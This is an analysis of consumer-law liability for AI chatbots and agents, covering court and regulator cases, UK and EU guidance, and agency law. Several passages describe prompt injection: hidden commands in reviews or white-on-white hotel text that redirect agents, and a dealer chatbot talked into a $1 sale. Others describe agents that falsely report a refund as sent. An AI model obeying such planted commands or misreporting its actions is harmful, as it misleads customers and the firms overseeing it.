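The rules on reimbursement are changing faster. The Australian government's Office of Impact Analysis says suppliers across the economy struggle to get the reimbursement that manufacturers owe them. A supplier can sue, but regulators cannot seek penalties. Ministers made such penalties a priority for 2026, and Autotalk Australia's *Auto industry backs penalties of up to $100m for manufacturer breaches* (2026) reports that the proposed maximum is $100 million. The car dealers who welcomed the proposal would benefit because they sell goods. A shop that rents its chatbot as a service would gain nothing unless the definition of goods also changed.

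## Proof, loss and enforcement

A shop has nothing to recover from its chatbot vendor until someone makes it pay for a false answer, and most false answers will never lead to a payment. The customer may not notice the error, may have kept no record of it, or may decide that $50 isn't worth disputing. Premise 5 requires someone who can prove the breach and has a reason to act, and there is often no such person when the breach is a single wrong answer about a refund.

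### What the customer has to prove

To recover money under section 18, the sofa customer has to prove what the chatbot told her, that it was misleading, and that she lost money because of it. The shop's own terms settle whether the answer was misleading. Whether it caused her loss depends on what she would have done if she had known the truth. The answer didn't cause the purchase if she had already ordered the sofa when she asked, or if she loved the fabric and would have taken the risk anyway.

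The sofa customer also has to prove the amount of her loss. Moffatt's damages came to roughly what Air Canada's chatbot had promised, because the reduced fare existed and a customer who knew the rules could have applied for it before flying. But a correct answer would only have stopped her from buying the sofa; it would not have given her a right of return. Her loss is therefore the $2,000 price minus whatever the sofa is worth now. If she can resell it for $800, she has lost $1,200.

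Some false answers cause no loss. The customer whose dishwasher broke after 14 months may drop her claim when the chatbot tells her the warranty has ended. If she learns the truth a month later, she can probably still make the claim, and a court would have little to compensate.

### When the conversation is gone

Many chat windows lose the conversation when the customer closes the page. Customers have no reason to save an answer they believe, so they usually look for it weeks later, when the shop refuses the refund. Moffatt had taken a screenshot, but few customers do.

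Asking the chatbot again may not reproduce the original answer, because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. The firm may also have changed the chatbot's instructions or switched to another model. Once Aesthetify had repaired its chatbot, anyone checking it for the false titles would not have found them.

The shop probably has a log of the conversation. In the EU and the UK, data protection law lets the customer ask for a copy of the personal data the shop holds about her, and the shop normally has a month to reply. That should cover a conversation linked to her account or email address. If she chatted without logging in, the shop may not know which conversation was hers. In other countries she may have to sue before she can demand the log, and small-claims tribunals tend to order little disclosure.

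A shop that deleted its chatbot logs quickly would be taking a risk, because a court can draw conclusions from missing evidence, as the tribunal did when Air Canada did not explain what the correct fare was. The CMA also advises firms to have an experienced person regularly review how their AI agents respond to customers, which they can hardly do without records.

An honest shop also needs the chat log to protect itself against misleading screenshots. A customer can edit the text of a web page in their browser before taking a screenshot, or crop out the message telling the chatbot to confirm a lifetime right of return.

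### How much the model's opacity matters

Respondents to the Australian review worried about a different gap in the evidence, the lack of technical information about AI models. Even experts find some models extremely difficult to explain, and a company may regard information about its model as valuable intellectual property. The Australian Treasury gives the example of an assistant on a business's website that recommends an unsuitable product, causing the buyer a significant loss. Without technical information about the assistant, the buyer may struggle to obtain damages.

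A customer can usually prove that a chatbot made a plain false statement without showing how the model produced it. The sofa customer needs evidence of what the chatbot said and of the shop's real terms, and neither requires looking inside the model. The Hamm court ordered Aesthetify to stop although nobody had established what caused the false titles. Similarly, a customer misled by a shop assistant doesn't have to prove why the assistant got the returns policy wrong.

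The Treasury's own example is harder to prove because it concerns a recommendation. To show that the recommendation misled her, the buyer may need to know what it was based on, for instance whether the retailer had told the assistant to favour brands that pay commission. Opacity also makes negligence harder to prove, since only the firm and its vendor know how they tested the system. Nor can a customer see whether the chatbot gave the same answer to 10 other people or 10,000, which would affect both the penalty and a regulator's interest in the case.

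In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make it easier to link fault to harm. In certain circumstances, courts would have presumed that the defendant's fault caused the AI system's output. Respondents disagreed about whether Australia should copy it, and the Treasury found too little evidence that Australia needed to. The Commission announced in 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. The presumption would not have helped the sofa customer under section 18, because she doesn't have to prove fault.

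### Five hundred misled customers and ten claims

Even customers with good evidence often fail to get a satisfactory outcome. The Treasury cites a 2023 survey of Australian consumers in which 31% of those who had recently had a problem and taken action had not yet resolved it. A third of the other 69% were unhappy with the result, so fewer than half of those who took action were satisfied. Only 23% of those surveyed had resolved the problem directly with the business.

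The survey covered failures of goods and services in general, and these figures describe people who already knew they had a problem. A customer misled by a chatbot must first discover that they were misled.

Suppose, for illustration, that a retailer's chatbot handles 100,000 chats a year and gives a false answer in 0.5% of them, misleading 500 customers. If those customers lose an average of $50, the total harm is $25,000. If 2% of them claim and win, the retailer pays 10 customers a total of $500.

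Suppose the retailer could halve the error rate by spending $5,000 a year on prewritten answers to the most common questions. Customers would be $12,500 better off, but the retailer would save only $250 in claims. About 40% of misled customers would have to claim for the savings to cover the $5,000. This calculation leaves out lost goodwill and staff time spent on complaints, which may cost the retailer more than the refunds do. Even so, liability without fault gives a firm little reason to improve its chatbot if hardly anyone enforces it.

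Raising the award for each claimant could make up for customers who don't claim. But for the 10 claimants to cost the retailer the full $25,000, each would have to receive $2,500 for a $50 loss. Misleading-conduct law in most countries compensates for the actual loss, so making the retailer pay the rest requires someone who can act for more than one customer.

### What a consumer association can do

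When no record of the original conversations survives, an association can question the chatbot itself and save the answers. In the Hamm case, a record of three answers from a single day was enough. The association sued under a German statute on injunctions that starts such cases in the higher regional court, which removes one stage of litigation. The judgment still came eleven months after Aesthetify received the claim.

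Aesthetify had to pay the €260 for the warning letter and the costs of the lawsuit, which were presumably much larger. The threatened fine of up to €250,000 would go to the state, and the court could instead order up to six months' detention for the managing directors.

The threat of a fine is limited. The order covers the three specialist titles. German courts extend such orders to statements that are the same in substance, but that would not include an invented refund rule. A fine also requires a culpable breach. Aesthetify was liable for the original answers whether or not it had been careless, but if a false title got past a well-designed filter, the company could argue that it was not at fault and should pay nothing.

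In the illustration, an association's injunction would prevent some future false answers but leave the 500 customers without compensation. Since October 2023, German associations have also been able to sue for compensation on behalf of at least 50 consumers with essentially similar claims. Such a suit might work if the chatbot had told everyone the same thing. If it invented a different rule in each conversation, the claims would hardly be similar. Under the UWG, the association would also have to prove fault.

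### Australia's case against JustAnswer

A regulator can obtain both an order to stop the conduct and money for customers. The nearest example so far concerns JustAnswer, an American company whose website connects people with experts in fields such as medicine, law and technology. According to the ACCC's *JustAnswer to pay $10m in penalties for misleading pricing representations*, a chat widget on the site told Australians that they could "join JustAnswer for only AU$2 (fully refundable)". JustAnswer then signed up those who joined for a subscription costing between A$45 and A$75 a month.

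JustAnswer admitted making the false price claim at least 4,225,950 times between November 2022 and August 2025. The Federal Court of Australia ordered it to pay a A$10 million penalty in *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v JustAnswer LLC* (2026), decided on 8 July. The penalty also covers false claims that the service was part of, or affiliated with, an official ombudsman. The site disclosed the monthly fee later in the sign-up process, but that did not make the earlier claim accurate.

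The JustAnswer case offers little guidance on hallucinations. Information Age's *JustAnswer fined $10m as subscription traps banned* calls the widget a chatbot, but it is not established whether AI wrote its messages. The A$2 claim was also part of the company's own sales process, and the company admitted the breaches, so nobody argued about attribution.

The JustAnswer case shows how a regulator can use a firm's own records. JustAnswer's customer service team had been labelling complaints with tags such as "unaware_mbr" and "Unsure_cost". Customers whose complaints carry the clearest tags get their subscription fees back automatically if the company still has their payment details. Customers with vaguer tags, and those who never complained, have to claim through a website. Those who never complained must claim within three months of JustAnswer first publishing a corrective notice on its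 site. Some of them may never visit the site again, so even a successful regulator has trouble reaching customers who don't know that a firm misled them.

The penalty works out at about A$2.37 for each false price claim, slightly more than the A$2 joining fee. The law allowed a far higher penalty. For each breach by a company, the maximum is A$50 million or three times the benefit it gained, whichever is greater. If a court can't determine the benefit, 30% of the company's turnover is used instead of three times the benefit.

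A regulator would be unlikely to pursue the retailer in the illustration. JustAnswer had to pay A$100,000 towards the ACCC's costs, and a similar case would cost several times the $25,000 of harm the retailer caused. If one vendor supplied the same chatbot to 1,000 such retailers, their customers would lose $25 million a year in total, but each regulator's file would show only a small shop with a handful of complaints. The vendor could see the pattern, but misleading-conduct law does not clearly require it to tell anyone.

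Australian consumer groups could fill part of this gap. Section 232 of the Australian Consumer Law lets the regulator "or any other person" apply for an injunction, so an association could bring a case similar to the one in Hamm. But only the regulator can ask for refunds for customers who are not parties to the case.

The table compares what each route requires and what it could yield.

| | Individual claim | Association's injunction | Regulator's action |
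|---|---|---|---|
| What the claimant must prove | The words, that they misled, and the loss; also carelessness in negligence | The words and that they were likely to mislead | The same, plus the scale of the conduct if it wants a large penalty |
| Money at stake | C$812.02 in *Moffatt*, including interest and fees | €260 in Hamm, then up to €250,000 for each further culpable breach | A$10 million and refunds for JustAnswer; in the UK, up to 10% of worldwide turnover and possibly compensation |
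| Who receives it | The customer | The association recovers its costs; the state keeps any fine | The state keeps the penalty; customers get the refunds |
| Effect in the illustration | $500 to 10 customers | Fewer false answers later, nothing for past ones | Up to $25,000 in refunds and a penalty, if the regulator acts at all |

### Enforcement in the United States

The sofa customer could not sue under the FTC Act, and the FTC would have trouble getting her money back. In 2021 the Supreme Court held that the agency cannot obtain refunds through its usual power to seek injunctions in court. It can still seek them by a slower route, but only for conduct that a reasonable person would have known was dishonest or fraudulent. A shop that didn't know what its chatbot was telling customers would have a good defence.

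The FTC has stronger powers where a more specific statute applies. The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2026) accuses JustAnswer of breaching both section 5 and the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act, which requires online sellers to disclose subscription terms clearly before charging. The Act allows penalties and refunds, but it wouldn't help with a returns policy that a chatbot invented for a sofa, because no subscription is involved.

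Michigan Public (2026) reports that JustAnswer's American chatbot, Pearl, asked visitors about their problem and then sent them a form to join for $1 or $5, and that the FTC had been investigating the company since 2022. According to Mondaq's *A New Year, A New FTC Subscription Action*, the form mentioned the recurring fee in a short paragraph above the "Confirm Now" button, but the chat offering membership for $5 stayed on the screen beside it. The FTC alleges that consumers were unlikely to understand they were taking out a subscription.

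If a court accepts the FTC's argument against JustAnswer, American firms will find it harder to argue that correct terms on the next page make up for a chatbot's misstatement. In April 2026 JustAnswer asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that its payment pages clearly disclose the fee and the automatic renewal (MLex, *JustAnswer moves to dismiss US FTC's ROSCA complaint over misleading subscription signups*, 2026). No ruling on that request is known.

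Consumers can bring their own claims under state law, and some statutes make small claims more worthwhile. New York's statute lets a successful consumer recover at least $50 even if she lost less, and the court can add her lawyer's fees. One customer could bring a class action for everyone the chatbot misled, but the lawyers would need to show that the answers were alike. Many firms' terms also require customers to bring disputes individually before a private arbitrator, and the Supreme Court has largely upheld such clauses since 2011.

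No American court is known to have decided a case like *Moffatt*, though small-claims decisions rarely attract attention. *Is Your Business Liable for What Your AI Chatbot Tells Customers?*, by the lawyer John Di Giacomo, sets out the claims a customer could bring under state deceptive-practices statutes and warranty law. But its main example is *Moffatt*, a Canadian ruling, and its FTC example, DoNotPay, concerned advertising. Di Giacomo is probably right that the customer has a claim, but no published American judgment shows how a court would treat the chatbot's answer.

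### What state attorneys general are suing over

State attorneys general can sue on the public's behalf under the same state statutes. They have increasingly used long-standing consumer, licensing, privacy and advertising laws against AI companies, according to PYMNTS's *State AGs Expand AI Enforcement Using Traditional Consumer Protection Laws* (2026). Their largest group of cases concerns OpenAI.

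On 14 October 2026 Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate lawsuits against OpenAI in their own courts. WDBO's *States sue AI giant OpenAI* (2026) reports that Iowa alleges ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to harm themselves or others. OpenAI replied that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them. Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims* reports that Texas has sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, alleging that ChatGPT often gives harmful advice and is addictive to children.

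These cases don't directly test the sofa example, because ChatGPT is a general-purpose assistant and the harm comes from its advice on health and safety, not from false statements about the seller's terms. At least part of the legal theory also concerns OpenAI's own advertising. *Attorney General Mayes Announces Lawsuit against OpenAI for Deceiving Arizonans*, from the Arizona Attorney General's Office, describes the deception as concerning ChatGPT's safety. A state could win on that ground without a court deciding whether each harmful answer was a misleading statement by OpenAI.

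States have resources that individual customers lack. In August 2026, Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement that ended a trial over teenage social media addiction and settled claims by nearly every state. Harm to children can unite attorneys general from both parties, but a similar coalition seems unlikely to form over chatbot misstatements about returns policies.

### The tally so far

No regulator in Australia or the United States is known to have sued in 2026 over a refund rule, price or qualification that a service chatbot hallucinated. No such case is known in the UK or Canada either, but a small case brought by a local or provincial authority could easily go unreported.

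| Jurisdiction | Action in 2026 | What it concerned | Outcome by early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | ACCC against JustAnswer | Chat widget's false price for the firm's own service | A$10 million penalty and refunds |
| US, federal | FTC against JustAnswer | Chatbot's statement about the joining fee | Pending, as far as is known |
| US, states | Eight states, and separately Texas, against OpenAI | Harmful output and safety claims for a general-purpose assistant | Pending, as far as is known |
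| UK | CMA guidance | Firms' responsibility for their AI agents | No chatbot lawsuit known |
| New Zealand | Commerce Commission guidance | Firms' responsibility for chatbots, AI-written advertising and pricing tools | No chatbot lawsuit known |
| Canada | None known | | |

The New Zealand guidance comes closest to the sofa example. In November 2026 the Commerce Commission told businesses that they can be held responsible under the Fair Trading Act 1986 if a chatbot promises a refund policy they do not offer, even if an outside provider supplied the tool. News Wire's *Commerce Commission AI guidance for New Zealand businesses* (2026) notes that the guidance creates no new law. It explains how the regulator interprets the existing Act, but no court has yet confirmed that interpretation.

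Cases may be scarce because costly false answers are rare or because customers do not notice them. Firms may also quietly refund anyone who produces a screenshot, which in the illustration would cost the retailer $500 a year and keep the question out of court. No public figures show which explanation is right, and the chat logs that could show it belong to the firms.

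## AI agents that act for the seller or the buyer

The cases so far have been about what a chatbot told a customer. An AI agent can also send a refund, cancel a booking or agree a price, and some agents now shop for the customer instead of serving the seller. People check fewer of an agent's steps, so a mistake is more likely to reach the customer before anyone notices it. Some of these mistakes are actions rather than statements, and some false statements are made to other software, not to a person.

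### What the UK regulator expects of firms

The CMA published guidance on AI agents on 9 March 2026. It starts by comparing agents with employees, then gives practical advice on training, monitoring and correcting AI agents.

Before launch, a firm should work out what data the agent needs and how to prompt it so that it respects customers' legal and contractual rights, obtains any consent the law requires, and doesn't mislead people by what it says or leaves out. The firm should test the agent, or check that its supplier has done so. After launch, a person should keep checking the agent's decisions. If the agent makes mistakes, the firm should quickly change the prompts or workflow, especially if the agent deals with large numbers of people or with vulnerable customers.

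One of the CMA's examples is an AI agent that processes refunds. A British customer may be entitled to a refund because the goods are faulty, because she bought them online and changed her mind, or because the shop accepts returns for longer than the law requires. The time limits differ, and in the CMA's example the agent doesn't always apply the shop's own extended period. It could refuse a customer on day 40 of a 60-day policy while applying every statutory rule correctly. Regular human review of the agent's conversations with customers is supposed to catch such errors.

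Another example is a comparison service whose agent asks customers for their preferences and recommends the cheapest matching deals. The results have to be accurate and match what the customer asked for. The firm also has to disclose how much of the market it searched, how it ranks results and what links it has with suppliers.

The guidance is ambiguous about fault. The CMA warns that a firm may break the law if it doesn't train its agent properly or doesn't act quickly on problems, which suggests that a careful firm wouldn't be liable. But it also states that the firm will ultimately be responsible if the agent does something illegal. The second statement fits the 2024 Act better, because the Act doesn't require a regulator to prove fault. Training and monitoring can therefore reduce the number of breaches, and perhaps the fine, but they don't excuse the remaining breaches.

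Cripps notes that the guidance has no statutory footing. It does not bind courts, so a judge who rejected the comparison with employees could ignore it. It still carries weight in practice, because since April 2025 the CMA has been able to decide that a firm has broken consumer law and fine it without going to court first, though the firm can appeal.

On the same day the CMA published a research paper, *Agentic AI and consumers*, which describes the agents firms were using at the time. Most handled narrow tasks, such as customer service requests or refunds, had little authority of their own and often passed difficult cases to staff. The paper also reports industry doubts about reliability and predictions that firms will delay or abandon many projects. The harder problems of attribution therefore mostly concern agents that firms are only beginning to use.

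### Attribution when the firm controls less

The Hamm court attributed the chatbot's answers to Aesthetify because the company had set the system going and had sufficient influence over it. Both reasons apply to a simple chatbot. When an agent works with little supervision, the company has still set it going but may not have sufficient influence over it.

Suppose the furniture shop replaces its chatbot with an agent that handles returns from start to finish. The agent keeps notes on past cases and uses them to revise its own instructions. It books collections through a courier's tool, sends refunds through a payment company's tool, and uses another firm's translation service to write to customers in their own language. Staff have sometimes made exceptions for angry customers, and after a few weeks the agent uses its notes on those cases to write an instruction, which nobody at the shop has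 read, that custom sofas can be returned within 60 days.

The shop now has less influence over its agent than Aesthetify had over its chatbot. Aesthetify stopped the false titles with an instruction and a word filter, but the shop's agent might revise any instruction it receives, and the shop can't adjust the other firms' tools. The shop could truthfully argue that it has no decisive influence over what the agent tells customers about returns.

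The shop can still switch the agent off, take away its tools or require a person to approve every change to its instructions. If courts counted only the control a firm had chosen to keep, firms could reduce their liability by supervising less. A better test is how much control the firm could have had, and the shop could have had nearly complete control.

The shop set the agent going, however independent the agent becomes. On its own, though, that reason would also make the shop liable if the courier's tool texted the customer a false delivery time under the courier's name, since that too would never have happened if the shop hadn't started the agent. A court would need a limit, and one based on the customer's point of view is that the shop answers for what the agent tells people in the shop's name, on the business the shop gave it. The shop would then be responsible for a mistranslated returns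 policy, which the customer reads as the shop's own statement, but not for the courier's text. The Australian High Court applied a similar test in the Google case when it considered whose message the audience would take it to be.

Liability is harder to judge when an outsider hijacks the agent. *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection* (Busch 2026), an issue paper for the think tank CERRE, describes prompt injection, an attack that hides commands in material the agent reads. A rival could post a product review with a hidden command telling the agent to say that the shop no longer accepts returns. The customer still reads the false answer as the shop's, but the outsider chose the words and the shop never wanted them. The closest older parallel is someone who sneaks into a shop and swaps the price tags, and most people would hesitate to say that the shop had misled anyone. But the shop decided to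 let its agent read strangers' reviews, and only the shop could have prevented the attack. No court is known to have decided such a case.

Where liability depends on fault, the customer can benefit when the firm has less control over its agent. Nobody at the shop saw the sentence on custom sofas, so she can't prove that anyone was careless about it, but she can point to the decision to let the agent rewrite its own instructions without review. A careful firm would have foreseen that some of the revisions would be wrong, even if it couldn't have guessed which.

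### Statements, acts and promises

Misleading-conduct law covers only part of what an agent can get wrong.

| What the shop's agent does | The customer's main claim | What misleading-conduct law adds |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses a refund for a faulty toaster without giving a reason | Her right to a refund | Little for her; a regulator may object to the obstruction |
| Tells her wrongly that she is too late for a refund | Her right to a refund | Compensation for any further loss, and a basis for an order to stop |
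| Confirms a refund although the payment failed | Her right to a refund | Compensation for any loss from believing it |
| Agrees to a discount that the shop had forbidden | The promise, if it binds the shop | Compensation if the promise doesn't bind |

When an agent wrongly refuses a refund, the customer can rely on her right to the refund. She doesn't have to show that anyone misled her or that the shop was careless, because the shop owes the refund however the mistake arose. The toaster customer is therefore better off than the sofa customer, who had no right of return and could rely only on the false statement. A warning that AI makes mistakes doesn't affect the toaster customer's claim either, because the shop's debt doesn't depend on what she understood.

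Misleading-conduct law becomes relevant when a shop's agent explains why it is refusing a refund. If it wrongly tells a customer that the refund period has ended and she gives up, the shop has misled her about her rights. An agent can also wear customers down without saying anything false, for example by repeatedly asking for the same photograph of a toaster. The CMA tells firms not to make it difficult for customers to exercise their rights, and the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive treats disproportionate obstacles of this kind as a sign of an aggressive practice. DRCF's *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026), a discussion paper from a forum of UK regulators, raises the possibility that customers will struggle to contest an agent's refusal of a refund. The paper is not policy, but the concern is reasonable, because customers cannot easily enforce their rights if every complaint goes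 back to the same agent.

Agents can also falsely report their own actions, which chatbots without tools could hardly do. For example, a payment tool may return an error, and the model may still write that the refund is on its way because such conversations usually end that way. The customer then stops pursuing the refund and misses the deadline for disputing the charge with her bank. The shop could have prevented this by taking the confirmation directly from the payment record instead of letting the model write it.

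Proof is easier here than with a chatbot's misstatement. A customer may never discover that an answer about returns was false, but she will probably notice that $80 hasn't arrived, and the payment company has a record of every attempt to send it.

### When an unauthorised discount binds the shop

In agency law, an agent is a person who acts for someone else, the principal. A shop assistant who sells a sofa binds the shop because the shop has authorised her to sell. If the shop has privately told her never to give more than 10% off and she gives a customer 30%, the sale normally still binds the shop under the doctrine of apparent authority.

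Under English law, the test is whether the principal, by its words or conduct, led the customer to believe that the agent had authority, and whether the customer relied on that belief. The customer loses if she knew, or had good reason to suspect, that the agent lacked authority. The impression has to come from the principal, so an assistant can't create authority just by claiming to have it. In the example, the shop created the impression by putting the assistant behind the counter, and the customer had no way of knowing about the 10% limit.

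If the shop's AI agent has the same limit, the lowest price it may accept for a $2,000 sofa is $1,800. Suppose a customer negotiates with the agent, which agrees to $1,400, takes the payment and confirms the order. The next day the shop demands another $400. The shop's claim should fail, because it let the agent take payments and invited customers to negotiate with it.

A shop whose chatbot only answers questions has represented much less about the chatbot's authority than a shop whose agent can make sales. If the chatbot offers 30% off and the checkout price is still the full $2,000, the customer would struggle to show that the shop had let the chatbot set prices. The Hangzhou court used similar reasoning when it refused to hold a developer to a promise of 100,000 yuan made by the developer's assistant.

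Apparent authority may apply to software only by analogy, because an English judge held in a 2007 tax case that only a person with a mind can be an agent in law. Viewing the agent as a tool avoids this problem. In a 1971 case about a car park, Lord Denning treated a ticket machine as the owner's standing offer to anyone who put money in. On that approach, the $1,400 is the shop's offer, and a court would ask whether a reasonable customer would have taken it seriously.

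Both approaches protect the shop from absurd prices. A seller isn't bound by an offer the buyer must have known was a mistake, so a customer who talked the agent down to $100 would probably get nothing. In December 2023 a user told the chatbot of a Chevrolet dealer in California to agree with everything customers said, then got it to accept $1 for a new car. He could hardly have argued that the dealer had authorised that price, since he had told the chatbot to agree.

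A shop can also protect itself by publishing the limits of its agent's authority. If it posts a notice such as "Staff must confirm any discount above 10%", customers can't reasonably rely on the agent's offer of a larger discount. A general warning that AI makes mistakes doesn't identify those limits.

If the promise binds, the customer gets a $2,000 sofa for $1,400, saving $600. If it doesn't, the agent has misled her about the price, but under section 18 she can claim only what that cost her. If she turned down the same sofa at another shop for $1,700 and now has to pay $2,000, she can claim $300. If no other shop was cheaper, she can claim nothing.

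The rule on obvious mistakes becomes harder to apply when the buyer uses software too. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a fault on a cryptocurrency exchange led trading programs to make trades at about 250 times the market rate. The majority of Singapore's highest court asked what the person who programmed the winning side had known or believed, and let the trades stand because he had not known of any mistake. If other courts follow this reasoning, a customer whose AI agent buys a sofa mistakenly offered for $100 without consulting her might keep the bargain, even though she would have lost it if she had negotiated the purchase herself.

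### A false answer from one agent to another

A traveller pays €10 a month for a shopping agent. She tells it to book three nights in Lisbon for at most €650, with free cancellation. It contacts a hotel's agent, which replies that the stay costs €600 and that guests can cancel free of charge until the day before arrival. The traveller's agent books the room, but the rate is non-refundable. She falls ill, cancels a week ahead, and the hotel keeps the €600.

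The traveller's simplest argument is that free cancellation became part of the contract. The hotel let its agent conclude bookings, and cancellation terms are an ordinary part of a booking, so the reasoning about the discounted sofa applies. The hotel would reply that its agent had also sent a link to its standard terms, which rule out refunds. Courts often prefer a specific assurance to a standard term that contradicts it, and German law makes this an express rule. If the argument succeeds, she gets her €600 back, so she needs misleading-conduct law only if it fails. A consumer association needs that law either way to stop the hotel from repeating the statement.

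The hotel's statement is false, but the hotel could argue that it misled nobody, because only a program received it. Whether this argument is right depends partly on how the traveller uses her agent. If the agent shows her "€600, free cancellation" and she approves the booking, the hotel has misled her through the agent. If she lets the agent book without asking her, she has no belief about this hotel when the contract is made.

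The traveller can make three replies in that case. First, after the booking she believed she could cancel the room, so she didn't look for another, and the European directive also protects decisions to do nothing. Second, the directive lists false information separately from other ways of deceiving people. Third, a court that attributes the hotel agent's statements to the hotel can hardly refuse to attribute the booking made by the traveller's agent to her.

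English criminal law once had a similar gap, because judges doubted whether anyone could deceive a machine. Parliament closed it in the Fraud Act 2006, which covers false representations, even those made only to a device that responds without human involvement. Misleading-conduct law has no general equivalent.

Malloch and Rust (2026), in *Custobots and consumer law*, ask whether tests designed around human behaviour, such as the average consumer test, would still suit a market in which both sides use agents. The average consumer test works well enough for the hotel's plainly false statement. Germany's Federal Court of Justice faced a comparable question in 2012, in a case where an airline customer had typed "still unknown" as the name of a second passenger. The court asked how a person at the airline could have understood the entry, not how the booking software had processed it. Similarly,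 a court can ask what a reasonable traveller would take "free cancellation" to mean and ignore how the traveller's agent processed the words.

The test works less well where people and machines read differently. A program can read forty pages of terms before every booking, which the average consumer does not do. The hotel might argue that its standard terms corrected the false answer, since the traveller's agent had received both. If courts accepted this, customers would lose protection by using an agent, and hotels could avoid liability by putting unfavourable terms where only software would read them. A customer who asks a direct question should be able to rely on the answer without checking it, as the customer could in the Hungarian cable case.

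Some misleading content affects only machines. A hotel could hide a command on its website, in white text on a white background, telling visiting agents to treat its rooms as refundable. Busch gives the example of images with changes too small for people to see that alter how a program classifies the picture. The average consumer would see nothing misleading on such a page, so a test based on what that consumer understands fails to catch the problem unless the court looks at the effect on the booking.

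Proving reliance and loss may be easier for the traveller than for someone who booked without an agent. Her instruction to the agent is a dated record that she wanted free cancellation. If another hotel offered a cancellable room for €640, her agent would presumably have booked it. She would then have cancelled and paid nothing, so her loss is the full €600. If she had asked only for the cheapest room, her agent would have booked the same hotel, and the false statement would have caused her no loss.

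The provider of the traveller's agent probably owes her nothing for this error. A firm that sells a service has to perform it with reasonable care, but a careful human travel agent would also have trusted a hotel's answer about its own rooms. The provider would be more likely to be liable if its agent had received the contradictory terms and hadn't compared them. Its position would also be different if the agent had combined the hotel with a flight, because EU law makes the organiser of a package holiday responsible for the whole trip. Busch notes that it is unclear how terms such as "organiser" apply when an AI agent puts the trip together.

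### A true offer that the buyer's agent misreports

Suppose now that the hotel's agent correctly states that the rate is non-refundable, but the traveller's agent tells her she can cancel free of charge. She approves the booking, falls ill and loses the same €600.

The hotel has misled no one and can probably keep the money. It made a truthful offer, and software the traveller had chosen to act for her accepted it. In the EU, consumers can usually cancel an online purchase within 14 days, but that right doesn't cover hotel bookings for fixed dates. The rules on unauthorised card payments probably wouldn't help her either, because she had given the agent permission to pay.

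Unlike the developer of a general-purpose assistant, the agent's provider can't easily argue that the false answer was about someone else's business. The traveller's agent in effect told her that it had found what she asked for, which is a false statement about the provider's own service, so the European directive should apply. Australia's exemption for information providers also fits poorly, because the provider sells a booking service as well as information. The CMA's example of the comparison service supports liability too, because its results have to match the customer's criteria.

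The CMA's research paper considers a personal shopping and finance agent that switches providers and makes purchases within limits set by the user. Its list of risks under consumer law includes switching decisions that don't reflect the consumer's preferences, and its list of safeguards includes "liability if agent acts outside customer instructions". The CMA calls both lists illustrative and doesn't explain which existing rule would create that liability. Busch finds that EU consumer law gives little guidance on how to divide such losses between the consumer, the agent's provider and the trader.

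Even with a good claim, the traveller might recover little. UK law doesn't let a firm exclude its duty to act for a consumer with reasonable care, but a firm may try to limit its liability to the price of the service, subject to a fairness test. This traveller pays €10 a month. A court might well find such a limit unfair because the service is meant to spend her money, but she would have to go to court to find out.

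She also has a problem of proof that didn't arise with the shop's chatbot. She sees the same promise of free cancellation and the same refusal from the hotel whether the hotel's agent misstated the terms or her own agent misreported them. Each firm can blame the other. The records of the exchange between the two agents would settle the matter, but the firms hold them. Most people would drop a €600 claim against two defendants, one of them perhaps abroad.

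### How serious the gaps are

The most serious gap in the law concerns losses caused when a buyer's AI agent makes a mistake. These losses can occur even when the seller is honest, they could affect every purchase an agent makes, and no clear rule stops them from falling on the person who can do least about them. The problem will grow if agents handle between 10% and 20% of online purchases in 2030, as a Morgan Stanley estimate cited by Busch suggests they could.

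Manipulation of agents ranks next. Hidden commands can cause larger losses than an ordinary mistake because an attacker can target payments or personal data. The rules against misleading people also don't obviously cover text that no person sees. This problem ranks lower because the worst cases are already fraud or computer crime, and existing consumer law could cover much of the rest if courts looked at the effect on the consumer's purchase.

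An agent's provider may also have a conflict of interest. A provider that sells its own goods or takes commission has a reason to steer purchases, and the customer can't see why her agent chose one product over another. The European Law Institute, an association of legal scholars and practitioners, has proposed requiring providers to disclose such conflicts. Existing rules already cover much of this. Busch expects the wording of the EU's duty to explain rankings and disclose paid placement to extend to agents' recommendations, and the Trivago case dealt with steering by commission.

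The most awkward gap for firms concerns consent. EU law requires an online buyer to acknowledge explicitly that an order obliges her to pay, usually by pressing a labelled button. It is uncertain whether an agent can do this for her, and there is no button when an agent exchanges data directly with a seller's system. Busch counts this among the most urgent gaps, along with doubts about whether contracts made by agents are valid. If a seller doesn't comply with the button rule, the contract doesn't bind the consumer, so the uncertainty is a greater risk for sellers than for buyers.

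Sellers' agents are the least pressing case. Even if an agent rewrites its own instructions, a firm still deployed it, the chat window still shows a name, and the customer keeps her existing rights over wrongful acts.

### The EU's proposal and the case for waiting

The EU moved first. On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a regulation that would apply directly in every member state and replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive. The Commission intends to keep the substance of the existing rules on misleading actions and omissions. The Hamm court's reasoning on attribution should therefore survive, since the court found that it fitted the directive's broad definition of a commercial practice.

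The proposal also contains two articles on agents that conclude contracts for consumers. Dolejš, in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*, an article in the Czech trade press, explains what they would require. The firm offering such an agent would have to give consumers clear tools for setting its limits. Before first use, the consumer would have to choose one of three levels of independence:

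- She confirms every contract.
- She confirms only some contracts, according to criteria such as a maximum price.
- She confirms none, and the agent buys on its own.

The rules would cover simple rule-based shopping tools as well as AI, and would apply even if the user approved every purchase. The user could change the setting at any time. Whenever the agent asks for her consent, it would first have to give her the main facts about the contract, including the price and the seller's identity. A duty to provide information is also meant to stop agents from becoming "double agents".

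In the hotel example, these rules would at least show whether the traveller had chosen to let her agent book alone. But none of the duties Dolejš describes determines who bears the €600 when one of the agents gets the cancellation terms wrong. Even if she had chosen to confirm every contract, she would have seen "free cancellation" and confirmed the booking.

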